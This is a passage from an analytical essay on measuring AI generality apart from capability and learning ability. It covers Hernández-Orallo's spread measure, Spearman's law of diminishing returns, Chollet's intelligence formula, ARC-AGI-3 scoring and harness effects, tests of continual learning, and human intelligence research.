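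Capability and generality can diverge in individual programs. Two programs looked for arithmetic progressions, and both reached high capability scores, between 11 and 12. They were less general than most of the people because they solved some hard series built on progressions but failed simple ones built on anything else. MagicHaskeller, a system that writes small programs to fit examples and was not made specifically for letter series, scored in the middle of the human range on both measures. Programs that always gave the same letter had low capability, and most of them were not general either.

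Object recognition produced by far the strongest link between capability and generality, a correlation of 0.92. The data came from an earlier study in which people, macaques and six neural networks were shown a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it contained. Humans scored highest on both measures. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn against reading much into this. The test covered only a small range of difficulty, so an agent that did well had little room to fail gradually, and its curve was bound to look like a step. The study had also pooled its subjects into eight groups, one of 1,472 people and another of five monkeys. The correlation therefore rests on only eight points and may be a product of the test's design, which makes it weak evidence of a link. The results on the least distorted pictures are more informative. Humans and monkeys always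 scored above 0.6 on these, and none of the networks did so consistently.

In a test of memory for smells, ten rats each had to tell a new smell from those they had already met, of which there were about 70 by the end of the longest sessions. Experimenters usually score this test by counting how many correct choices a rat makes in a row from the start, assuming that it will do perfectly until its memory is full and then collapse. But the rats' curves were nearly flat, with an average normalised generality of 0.28. They began to slip well before any supposed limit and carried on at much the same rate after it. The generality measure thus cast doubt on the fixed memory capacity that the standard score assumes, which is a use other than ranking the rats.

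Other tests had no independent scale of difficulty available, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues counted an item as hard if other agents did badly on it. This allowed them to include Atari games, two computer chess championships, 53 orangutans tested on problems about physical objects, and a set of tests given to children and apes. But it makes an agent's generality depend once again on which other agents are tested, which the measure was supposed to avoid. In their discussion of the chess results, they also describe the 2015 championship as showing higher generality than the 2005 one, but the printed averages are 0.41 for 2015 and 0.73 for 2005.

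Across the 13 analyses, the correlation between capability and normalised generality ranged from −0.32 to 0.92, with a median of 0.11. Nine were between −0.2 and 0.2. A strong general link between the two therefore looks unlikely on tests of this sort, though most of the correlations come from small or unusual groups.

A more serious reason for caution about breadth is that the people in the maze study were tested only on mazes, and the rats only on smells. High generality on such a test means reliable performance within one kind of task. A Go program that solved every Go problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it would get a perfect +1, even though it can only play Go. Measuring breadth as most people understand it requires items from many kinds of task, all placed on a single scale of difficulty.

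### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Charles Spearman, who discovered the g factor, also reported a pattern that bears on whether more capable agents are less general. He divided people's test results into normal-ability and low-ability groups and calculated how strongly the tests correlated within each. The average correlation was 0.78 in the low-ability group but only 0.47 in the normal-ability group. The more able people were, the less well their scores on one test predicted their scores on another, a pattern psychologists call Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

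Spearman compared the weaker correlations between abilities in more able people to the economic law of diminishing returns. A person who already has plenty of mental "energy" gains less from having more, and hard problems then depend on a mixture of specialised skills. Later psychologists suggested that a central process can act as a bottleneck. If it works badly, it holds back everything that relies on it to about the same degree, whereas people without such a deficit can be good at some things and mediocre at others.

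The law may not be real. Able people can solve many of the items on a standard test without much thought, so the test may not engage their general ability. When the psychologists Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to the abler group and easier ones to the less able group, the abler group had the higher correlations. Arthur Jensen, a prominent defender of the g factor, noticed that scores usually vary less within high-ability groups, which lowers the correlations for purely statistical reasons. In 2013 Murray and colleagues suggested that the law might be a statistical artefact.

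Hernández-Orallo looked for the same pattern in AI, where he could choose the agents and tasks more freely. If the law held, the strongest programs would be collections of specialized techniques, and AI would become less general as it advanced.

His first data came from a 2015 competition for programs that play video games they have not seen before. The data covered 23 programs and 245 tasks (49 games with five levels each), and each program attempted each task five times. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, so being good at one game was a poor predictor of being good at another. He ranked the programs by ability, took overlapping groups from the ranking, and calculated the average correlation in each group. These averages showed no clear trend from the weakest groups to the strongest.

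He then matched harder tasks with abler programs to address the objection that able agents find the tests too easy. Higher levels of the games were not noticeably harder (the correlation between level and success was −0.03), so he measured difficulty by the programs' own failure rates instead. The correlations between tasks then rose a little with ability, the opposite of Spearman's law, but the rise was statistically significant for only two of the six group sizes he tried.

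The other experiment was far more artificial. Its worlds were rows of 21 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, which changed at every step according to one of 256 fixed rules. An agent sat on a cell, saw its two neighbours, and could move or change the cell's value. It earned rewards for having 1s nearby. Hernández-Orallo generated 400 agents at random and ran them under all 256 rules. The average correlation between tasks was 0.125, but he suspected that this came from agents that simply wrote 1s wherever they went. So he reversed the reward for half of the tasks and let a new set of 256 agents observe their rewards. The correlation fell to 0.004. The original correlation had come from a trick that earned rewards under every rule, not from flexible behaviour. Other benchmarks could have the same problem if their tasks all reward the same habit.

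When he again matched task difficulty to ability, the correlation between tasks increased very slightly with ability. He suggested that the reverse of Spearman's law might hold, with more able agents showing stronger correlations between tasks suited to their level, but said that two cases with tiny effects could not establish it. The agents in both experiments also had so little general ability that it could hardly have shown diminishing returns.

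The 2021 paper restates the law in terms of individual agents, as a prediction that capability and generality will be negatively correlated. Only one of the 13 analyses gave a correlation that the paper treats as large enough to matter. This is evidence against a general trade-off, but it doesn't quite test Spearman's own claim, which is about correlations between tests within a group of people. Those correlations could differ between two groups whose individual curves are equally step-like, for instance because people's abilities vary less in one group.

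### Which scale of difficulty?

The one clearly negative correlation between capability and generality came from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' analysis of 419 computer programs that classify irises, a standard exercise in machine learning. The programs had to assign each of 150 flowers to one of three species from the length and width of its petals and sepals. The correlation was −0.32 when the researchers rated a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. It was +0.11 for the same programs and flowers when they rated difficulty by how many successive questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower.

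Which program was most general also depended on the scale. On the similarity scale it was a hybrid of a decision tree and a simple probability model, and on the tree scale it was a support vector machine, a method that draws boundaries between classes. Neither scale is obviously the correct one, so whether capability and generality are related for these programs has no single answer.

Stretching a scale can also change the results. On the test from 0 to 10, the journeyman and the coin-tosser both have a capability of 5. Suppose we relabel every difficulty h as h²/10, which keeps the order of the items and the length of the scale the same. The journeyman now solves everything up to 2.5 and has a capability of 2.5, while the coin-tosser still has 5. A perfect step stays a perfect step after any such stretching, so the diagnosis of full generality depends less on the choice of scale than the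 numbers for agents with less than full generality. If the new scale changes the order of the items, as with the irises, even a perfect step can stop being one.

The problem is worst when people and machines take the same test. Long multiplication is hard for people and trivial for a calculator, while recognising a friend in a crowd is easy for people and was for decades hard for machines. If difficulty is scaled to people, a machine's results will look erratic partly because the scale doesn't match what is hard for the machine.

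METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The recent paper *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* measures how much more or less often models succeed than that scale predicts. It also looks for features of the tasks that might explain the difference, such as whether they resemble the models' training material or have an exact score that is easy to check. If features like these explain most of the difference, a better scale would take them into account, and the same models would appear more general.

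One response is to use several scales instead of one. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* describes a method that rates each item on 18 dimensions, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. For spatial and physical reasoning, copying text without regard to its layout is level 0, and picturing where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3. An agent then gets a profile instead of one curve. The profile makes the agent's weaknesses easier to see, but it shows how capable the agent is on each dimension, not how general it is overall. To measure generality, someone still has to decide how to combine the 18 results.

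Other difficulties would remain on any scale. An agent that does nothing has a capability of zero and an M of zero, so its spread is also zero and its generality infinite. (The normalised version is undefined, because it divides zero by zero.) This absurd result shows that the measure describes the shape of an agent's competence and not the amount. A report of an agent's generality should therefore include its capability, or an agent that can do nothing will rank above a competent one.

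The measure also doesn't depend on how an agent succeeds. An agent might consist of a hundred narrow programs and a switch that picks the right one for each task. Hernández-Orallo discusses such systems in his 2019 paper and sees no strict line between them and general ones. Ignoring the difference seems right for measuring breadth, which concerns the range of tasks an agent can do. But it is a serious omission for measuring general-purpose learning, because the hundred programs may all fail at a new task.

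Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say their experiments measure only the competence an agent already has. They think the same measures could apply to learning, with items that test how well an agent acquires a skill, but this would complicate the notion of difficulty. For example, finding food depends on recognising it, so an agent that had learned to find food without being able to recognise it would be odd rather than general. The difficulty scale would become a network of interdependent skills, and would also have to account for how much help the learner received.

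### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues, who want evaluators to measure generality instead of intelligence, draw on the 2021 work. They criticize tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and others modelled on human IQ tests. They compare language models' scores on ARC-AGI with their scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and show that models that do well on one do not always do well on the other. They also show that the models rank differently on question answering, extracting information from text, and coding.

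These comparisons are charts of a limited selection of models, with no correlation coefficients. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component shared by models' scores on many benchmarks, which is a reason to doubt that the comparisons are typical. Even if ARC-AGI and LMArena do disagree, LMArena's votes on chat answers are an odd measure of practical usefulness, because people may prefer an answer that is friendly or well laid out. The charts do support the claim that a single test is a poor guide to everything else a model might do.

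Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests. "Generality" means that a system should do well at a wide range of tasks. "Stability" means that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test. "Realism" means that intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its success. They argue that an evaluator needs only generality.

In a thought experiment meant to show that generality can stand alone, three engineers each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for all three sports, and it copes with all of them. The second assumes that handball and badminton are the sports that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quantity captures the sports' conflicting demands. But the example assumes these results rather than demonstrating them. The first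 engineer also worked from a fixed list of tasks, which happened to include polo, and that robot might fail just as badly at a fourth sport.

They also offer a theorem that testing a model on n tasks instead of one reduces the error in its estimated performance by a factor of about √n. Their proof first derives an error with two parts, one that shrinks with more items per task and one that shrinks with more tasks. It then replaces both parts with a single term smaller than either, without justifying the step. The two-part version makes more sense, because adding geography questions doesn't help measure how good a model is at chemistry. Testing more kinds of task does give a better estimate of a model's average performance, but this follows from ordinary sampling and doesn't require a new concept of generality.

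The definitions themselves cause more trouble. Dhar and colleagues first define a model's generality as its average performance over all the tasks it might face. With tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10, the journeyman, the coin-tosser and the savant all have a generality of 0.5, and the novice has 0.2. This is just capability divided by 10. A few pages later they reject averages of this kind, on the good ground that two models with the same average may have very different curves, and define generality as 1 divided by spread. They credit this to the 2021 paper, but their formula for spread is different:

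spread² = ∫ (h − average difficulty of successes)² · ψ(h) dh

The 2021 formula compares an agent's successes with a step that starts at the easiest items. The new one measures how far they lie from the agent's own average, wherever that is. Adding a master, who solves everything up to 10, makes the effect clear:

| Agent | Average performance | 1 / spread, Dhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novice (everything up to 2) | 0.2 | 1.22 |
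| Journeyman (everything up to 5) | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Savant (only above 5) | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Coin-tosser (half of everything) | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Master (everything) | 1.0 | 0.11 |

The novice now scores about four times as high for generality as the journeyman, although both solve everything up to their limit and the journeyman can do all that the novice can. The master scores lowest, below someone who is guessing. For any agent whose curve is a perfect step, the squared spread is the cube of its capability divided by 12, so every gain in capability lowers its generality. The measure was meant to exclude capability but still depends on it, in the opposite direction from the average that Dhar and colleagues began with.

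The formula also gives the journeyman and the savant the same score, because it depends only on the length of the difficulty range that each agent's successes cover. Dhar and colleagues say that a small spread means good performance on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline, but under their formula an agent can have a small spread and still fail the easier tasks. An agent that solved only the items between difficulties 8 and 9 would have a generality of 3.46, higher than that of any agent in the table.

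The 2021 formula would fix this, and the advice to look at the whole curve instead of an average would then be sound. Evaluators would still need to measure capability, because the novice, the journeyman and the master all have a spread of zero under that formula, and anyone choosing among them for a job would need to know how difficult a problem each can solve.

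## How can the ability to learn be measured apart from skill already held?

A system can be skilled at many tasks without being able to learn anything new. To measure general-purpose learning, a tester has to watch an agent become competent at something it could not do before, and account for what the agent already knew and how much practice it had.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed the best-known way to measure the ability to learn apart from existing skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could probably have learned other things too. The same inference fails for machines, because a developer can give a machine skill at a task without giving it any general ability to learn. The developer can write the knowledge into the program, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or supply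 so much practice that hardly any situation is new.

Even a lookup table can become skilled through practice. Suppose a table stores many situations from a video game, each with a good response, and handles any new situation by copying the response to the most similar one. With enough entries it will play well, but adding entries never makes it better at handling situations unlike those it has stored. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

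### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over some range of tasks. The range matters because he thinks no mind is good at learning everything. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, for example, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. So he disagrees with Ruthenis's view that general intelligence is something a system either has or lacks.

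Each task in the range contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions, weighted by how much we value each task. Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system starts with. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how much more the test demands than a repeat of what worked in practice.

Chollet takes his units from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. His reference point for a task is the shortest program that does it well enough. The system's priors are the fraction of that program's information that its starting state already contains. Its experience is the relevant new information it receives at each step of practice, added up on the same scale. A fact counts as new until the system absorbs it,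 so the same fact may be counted many times for a slow learner. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the reference program's information still missing given both the starting state and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in practice. If that simplest program also passes the test, the difficulty is zero and the task contributes nothing to the measure of intelligence, however high the system's score.

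Suppose two agents learn a new game and both end up winning 80% of the time. The quick learner gets there after 10 actions and the slow learner after 1,000. A third agent, the coached one, also wins 80% of the time after 10 actions, but only because its developer had seen the game and built in most of the solution. With invented but plausible values, the formula gives:

| Agent | Actions | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Contribution |
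|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 |
| Slow learner | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Coached agent | 10 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

All three agents would score the same on a test of final skill. Counting actions distinguishes the slow learner, but the coached agent still looks as quick as the quick learner. The formula gives all three different scores. The quick learner's score is about seven times the slow learner's, rather than a hundred times, because many of the slow learner's actions gave it no relevant information.

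Nobody can calculate these values for a real agent, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. The formula is more useful as a guide for designing tests. Chollet recommends comparing systems only if they can learn the same tasks to the same standard and start with similar knowledge. The system that needs less experience to reach that standard is then the more intelligent one.

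It is less clear what should count as a prior. Chollet says that inborn strategies for learning are part of intelligence itself, so a test shouldn't correct for them. But his formula treats anything in the starting state that helps to specify the solution as a prior, and the starting state includes the learning procedure. A creature that evolved learning strategies well suited to its world could therefore score lower for having them.

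The formula also gives almost no credit to a system that can already do every task in the range. That is reasonable in a measure of learning, but it means the result indicates little about capability or breadth.

Much of the apparent disagreement between Chollet and the July 2022 argument is about words. He uses "intelligence" for general-purpose learning, which would fall under "generality" in the 2022 argument, and "skill" for roughly what "intelligence" means there. In the 2022 argument's terms, AlphaGo is therefore highly intelligent but narrow, while in Chollet's it is highly skilled but not very intelligent. Both vocabularies allow skill to vary separately from the ability to learn, and Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to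 efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced the first version of ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles that Dhar and colleagues later criticised. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles rely only on ideas that Chollet takes to be innate in people, such as objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals, so that nobody gains an advantage from having read more.

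Developers eventually found ways to train models to do well on these puzzles too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, explained how in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer can have a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC's colour code does. This shows that the model knew the format well, but doesn't show that it had seen the secret puzzles.

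ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player does. The instructions to an AI model include "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and a note on how to reply, but they don't explain what counts as winning or what the keys do. The model has to try things, notice when something promising happens, and guess the goal.

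Each game has several levels. *Schema* (2026), which describes an AI system for exploring unknown environments, counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. The first level is a tutorial that even random play sometimes completes. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. For example, a player who learns in level 1 that a certain block opens doors will need that knowledge in level 4, along with something new. Very little carries over from one game to the next. To check this, the designers counted two games as too alike if one program could play both and be less than half as long as two separate programs.

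### Scoring against people

The foundation scores an AI by how many actions it needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time. For each level, it divides the number of actions people needed by the number the AI needed and squares the result. If the human figure is 10, an AI that takes 10 actions gets 100%, one that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. The testers stop an AI at five times the human figure, so the slow learner with its 1,000 actions would get nothing. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6, so an AI that finishes only the first level, at the human rate, gets 1/21 of the total score, or about 5%.

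To get the human figures, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that they passed this test, not that a typical person can solve them. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The human figure for each level is the median among people who completed it, so on the hardest levels an AI is compared with only the few who finished.

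*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the previous year's contest, equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. They are not quite the same, because a player uses some actions to find out how the game works and others to carry out the solution. Suppose someone who already knows a level needs at least 40 actions to finish it. A person who takes 60 on a first attempt has used 20 extra, and an AI that takes 50 has used 10. The AI used half as many extra actions as the person, but comparing totals makes it look only 1.2 times as efficient. Subtracting the minimum from both totals would measure learning better, and the foundation does estimate that minimum.

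The score also doesn't count anything that happens between actions. An AI can think for as long as its makers will pay for, and reject many plans before it presses a key. Unlike Chollet's formula, the score doesn't correct for priors. The foundation instead tries to choose games in which prior knowledge won't help, and keeps 110 of them private. It has released a program that gets 100% on the 25 public games by replaying human moves, to show that a high score on those games may mean little.

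### The scores so far

At release, the best AI models scored below 1% on the games. According to the April revision of the foundation's paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the official table with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%. If each game had six levels, a model would score about 0.50% by finishing the first level of one game in ten.

| 2026 | System | Software around the model | Score |
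|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | minimal | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | minimal | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The two September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now reports that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted.

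The latest results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article for the technology site Paktechstan. He reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter, and that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%. Tufa Labs had won the preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58%, on three hidden games. Competition entries run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours. But designers build them specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so an entry's score reflects what its designers learned about such games as well as what the program learns while playing.

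### The model or the harness?

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers. The same Astra model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* supports the claim in its title by pointing out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

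OpenAI had described the reason for such gaps in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and dropped the oldest parts of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to choose each move with only a partial record of earlier moves and a few notes. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but the foundation's own tests of Astra later supported the same conclusion.

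The adapter holds no knowledge of the games. It stores and condenses what the model has produced, including everything the model has discovered about the game. A model needs this memory to learn a game, for the same reason a person does, but memory isn't enough by itself. With reasoning retained and old material condensed, Sol got 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra got 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. Changing the model made at least as much difference as changing the harness. The learning takes place in the combination of model and harness.

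On this reading, 99.9% is the better estimate of how well Astra learns when it can remember, and 62.7% measures how well it performs when it has to write down everything worth keeping. The foundation has good reason to report the lower figure too, because the Standard harness is the same for every company's model. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8%, but those scores come from different conditions.

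Other harnesses contribute more than memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one called Retrodict, which makes a model check any proposed rule against all its past observations before it acts again. Another, Tycho, has the model build a working simulation of the game and look for evidence that the simulation is wrong. These are sound methods of inquiry, but the harnesses' designers supplied them, and a model that must be given them is a weaker learner than one that would adopt them unprompted. Tycho's reported score is 100%, but this was on the public games and has not been independently verified. Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%.

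A harness may also contain strategies that suit only certain games. Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses while looking at just three games, then tried these harnesses on other public games. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another, though neither game was among the original three. The foundation concludes that skill gained this way does not carry over to unfamiliar games, but this example shows that it can carry over to some and not others.

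The Duke result also bears on whether the games test learning or perception. People see a picture, while the models receive a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) contends that success at ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception rather than planning. If so, a low score may come from failing to recognise a wall, which would reveal little about how well the model learns. The foundation denies that perception held the models back, since Opus 4.6 could win with the right harness and the same numbers. That shows the model could read the grids in at least one game, but a harness that lets a model analyse the grid with code may help it perceive as well as learn.

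### Passing by inference

A player can also succeed in a new situation by working things out from what it already knows, with little learning there. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025), by the Obelisk Team at the Astera Institute, describes an agent built to do this. The agent's grid world contained zombies that harm it, "angels" that kill zombies, and blocks that it can use once, to kill something or break down a door. In training, the agent met each of these, but never all three together.

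The test put all three in one scene, with zombies roaming an open space, the angels shut in a room, and a single block. The better move was to break down the door and let the angels out, because the obvious one, killing a zombie with the block, would leave the agent defenceless against the rest. The agent ran through the scene three times in its world model before its one real attempt. That attempt went better than the first imagined one, though it earned well below the maximum reward. The agent had gained no new experience of the task between the two, but had recombined what it already knew about the parts.

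Chollet's formula would attribute most of this success to priors, because the agent started with a model of how everything in the scene behaved. If learning were measured by the number of actions taken, the same success would count as very fast learning. A player is unlikely to solve ARC-AGI-3 purely in imagination, since it cannot know what a key does before pressing it. But a strong reasoner may need only a few informative actions to deduce the rest. Astra's results are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. It kept notes in its own compact algebra, recording for instance which parts of a mechanism to lengthen or shorten and in what order.

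How much of an agent's work was inference hardly matters if the question is whether it can handle something new, but it matters more if the question is whether the agent retains anything afterward. Playing a game does not change Astra's weights, so unless the software supplies its old notes, Astra will start the same game next week with no memory of it.

### Testing what stays learned

ARC-AGI-3 cannot detect this kind of forgetting. It rewards memory from one level to the next, but an agent could forget everything after each game without lowering its score. Chollet's formula has the same gap because, for simplicity, he resets the system to its starting state before every task. He notes that the formula could be extended to cover a lifetime of learning.

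A test of continual learning, the lasting acquisition of skill without loss of earlier skills, has to return to old tasks. In the simplest design, an agent learns task A, then task B, and is then tested on A again. Forgetting is measured as its score on A just after learning it minus its score on A at the end. Suppose the agent scores 90% on A, learns B to the same standard, and then scores 30% on A. It would do well on any test that measured learning one task at a time, but it lost two-thirds of its score on A while learning B. An agent that never scored above 60% on either task but retained both skills would be more useful to someone who needed the tasks done in alternate weeks.

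A score on the old task can miss knowledge that has faded but still makes relearning faster. In the nineteenth century, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus studied his own memory by measuring savings, the share of the original effort that earlier learning spares a person the second time. An agent that needed 1,000 actions to master a game and 200 to master it again a month later would have savings of 80%. One that needed 10 both times would have savings of zero, showing no sign of having played before, even though it is a much better learner on Chollet's measure.

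Savings can also be measured on a task that is related but new. If an agent needs 500 actions to learn B from scratch but only 300 after learning A, then learning A has saved it 40% of the actions. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately unlike one another, which removes most of this effect. This keeps developers from using practice games to build in skill, but it also keeps an agent from showing that it builds on what it has learned. A test that includes the effect would need overlapping tasks, and would have to compare each agent with a fresh copy of itself that had not done the earlier ones. The tester would also have to decide whether saved notes count as the agent's memory. They should count if the agent will have them in real use, as a doctor has her case files, but not if the test is meant to measure what the model alone retains.

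## Do the two come apart in people?

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for over a century, and their most dependable finding is that scores on different tests correlate positively. People who are capable in one domain are usually capable in several, which seems to count against any separation between generality and intelligence. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the g factor drawn from these correlations typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in intelligence test scores.

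The correlation between people's scores on different tests is weaker than it sounds. Roughly half of the variation in scores is unrelated to g, and *g versus c* points out that tables of correlations often contain low, zero and even negative values. Hernández-Orallo notes that positive correlations keep reappearing as long as the tests don't depend on a particular culture or education, as tests of chess or Korean vocabulary do. But narrow experts excel at skills like these, so leaving them out makes people's abilities look more even than they are. Most of the tests also measure present skill rather than learning.

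### Three explanations of the correlations

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare three explanations of why the scores go together.

The traditional explanation is a single common cause. If you put mediocre thermometers in different places, their readings will rise and fall together because temperature drives them all. On this view, g is a real quantity in the mind that drives every test score in the same way. Nobody has established what g is, but candidates include working memory, brain size and how fast the brain processes information.

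Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation in 1916. Every test draws on many elementary processes, and any two tests share some of them. Suppose a mind has 100 such processes whose strengths are unrelated, and each test uses a random half of them. Two tests will share about 25 of their 50 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though the mind has no general ability.

The third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another to grow. A child with more words can follow more explanations, and understanding more of the world makes new words easier to learn. Van der Maas borrowed the mathematics from ecology. Let xᵢ be the level of one ability, Kᵢ the limit it would reach unaided, aᵢ its rate of growth, and Mᵢⱼ the strength of the help it gets from another ability j. Then

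dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability therefore ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others have added. If two abilities each gain a quarter of the other's level, and their limits vary equally across people but are uncorrelated, their adult levels will still correlate at about 0.47.

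Only the first explanation treats general intelligence as one thing. In the other two, g resembles an economic index, which summarises how many companies are doing but doesn't cause their success. Test scores alone can't show which explanation is right because, as van der Maas and colleagues explain, a one-factor model and a mutualism model can imply exactly the same correlations. All three explanations may be partly true.

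Studies that follow people over time give better evidence. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, testing 566 of them twice, about 18 months apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies gained more in abstract reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism predicts both effects and fitted the data better than a single common cause. Two tests can't rule out an outside influence such as a good school, which might raise vocabulary first and reasoning later. Still, if mutualism is even partly right, the correlations among adults reflect how their abilities developed together and do not show that the abilities are inseparable in adulthood.

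### The PhD and the child

The psychologist Raymond Cattell split intelligence into two broad abilities. Fluid ability is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the missing shape in a pattern. Crystallised ability is accumulated knowledge, such as knowing what words mean. He thought people use fluid ability to acquire crystallised ability. Fluid ability is not quite the same as general-purpose learning, since a person could solve a new puzzle and remember nothing about it the next day.

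The proponent of the July 2022 thesis later illustrated it by saying that someone with a PhD is more intelligent than a child but no more general. If "general" means broad, this is wrong. The PhD holder has much crystallised ability outside her subject. She can drive, read a lease, cook for six and book a train, none of which a six-year-old can do competently.

The claim is more plausible if it is about general-purpose learning, but still doubtful. Children pick up the accent of a new language more easily than most adults, but adults usually learn an unfamiliar board game faster. Fluid ability also rises through childhood. IQ scores hide this because they compare people with others of the same age, so an adult who scores 120 can solve harder puzzles than a child with the same score.

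A better comparison would be between the PhD holder and a former classmate who did just as well on every test at 18 and then went to work in a shop. Ten years later, the PhD holder can solve problems in polymer chemistry that her classmate cannot even read, but there is no obvious reason why she should be quicker at learning Portuguese or carpentry. This is a plausible case of capability growing within one domain while general-purpose learning stays about the same. The separation may not be complete, because if vocabulary improves reasoning in the way the mutualism results suggest, years of study could also improve her fluid ability a little.

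### Savants

A savant has one skill far above the rest of his abilities. Many savants are autistic, and *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* describes them as often having deficits in social and other intellectual domains. One of the most familiar savant skills is calendar calculation, which means naming the weekday of a given date. *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* reports that FC, an autistic savant, named the right weekday for 18 of 20 dates between 1993 and 2031, when guessing would have got him about three. He said he thinks of the days as musical notes, with Monday as C and Sunday as B.

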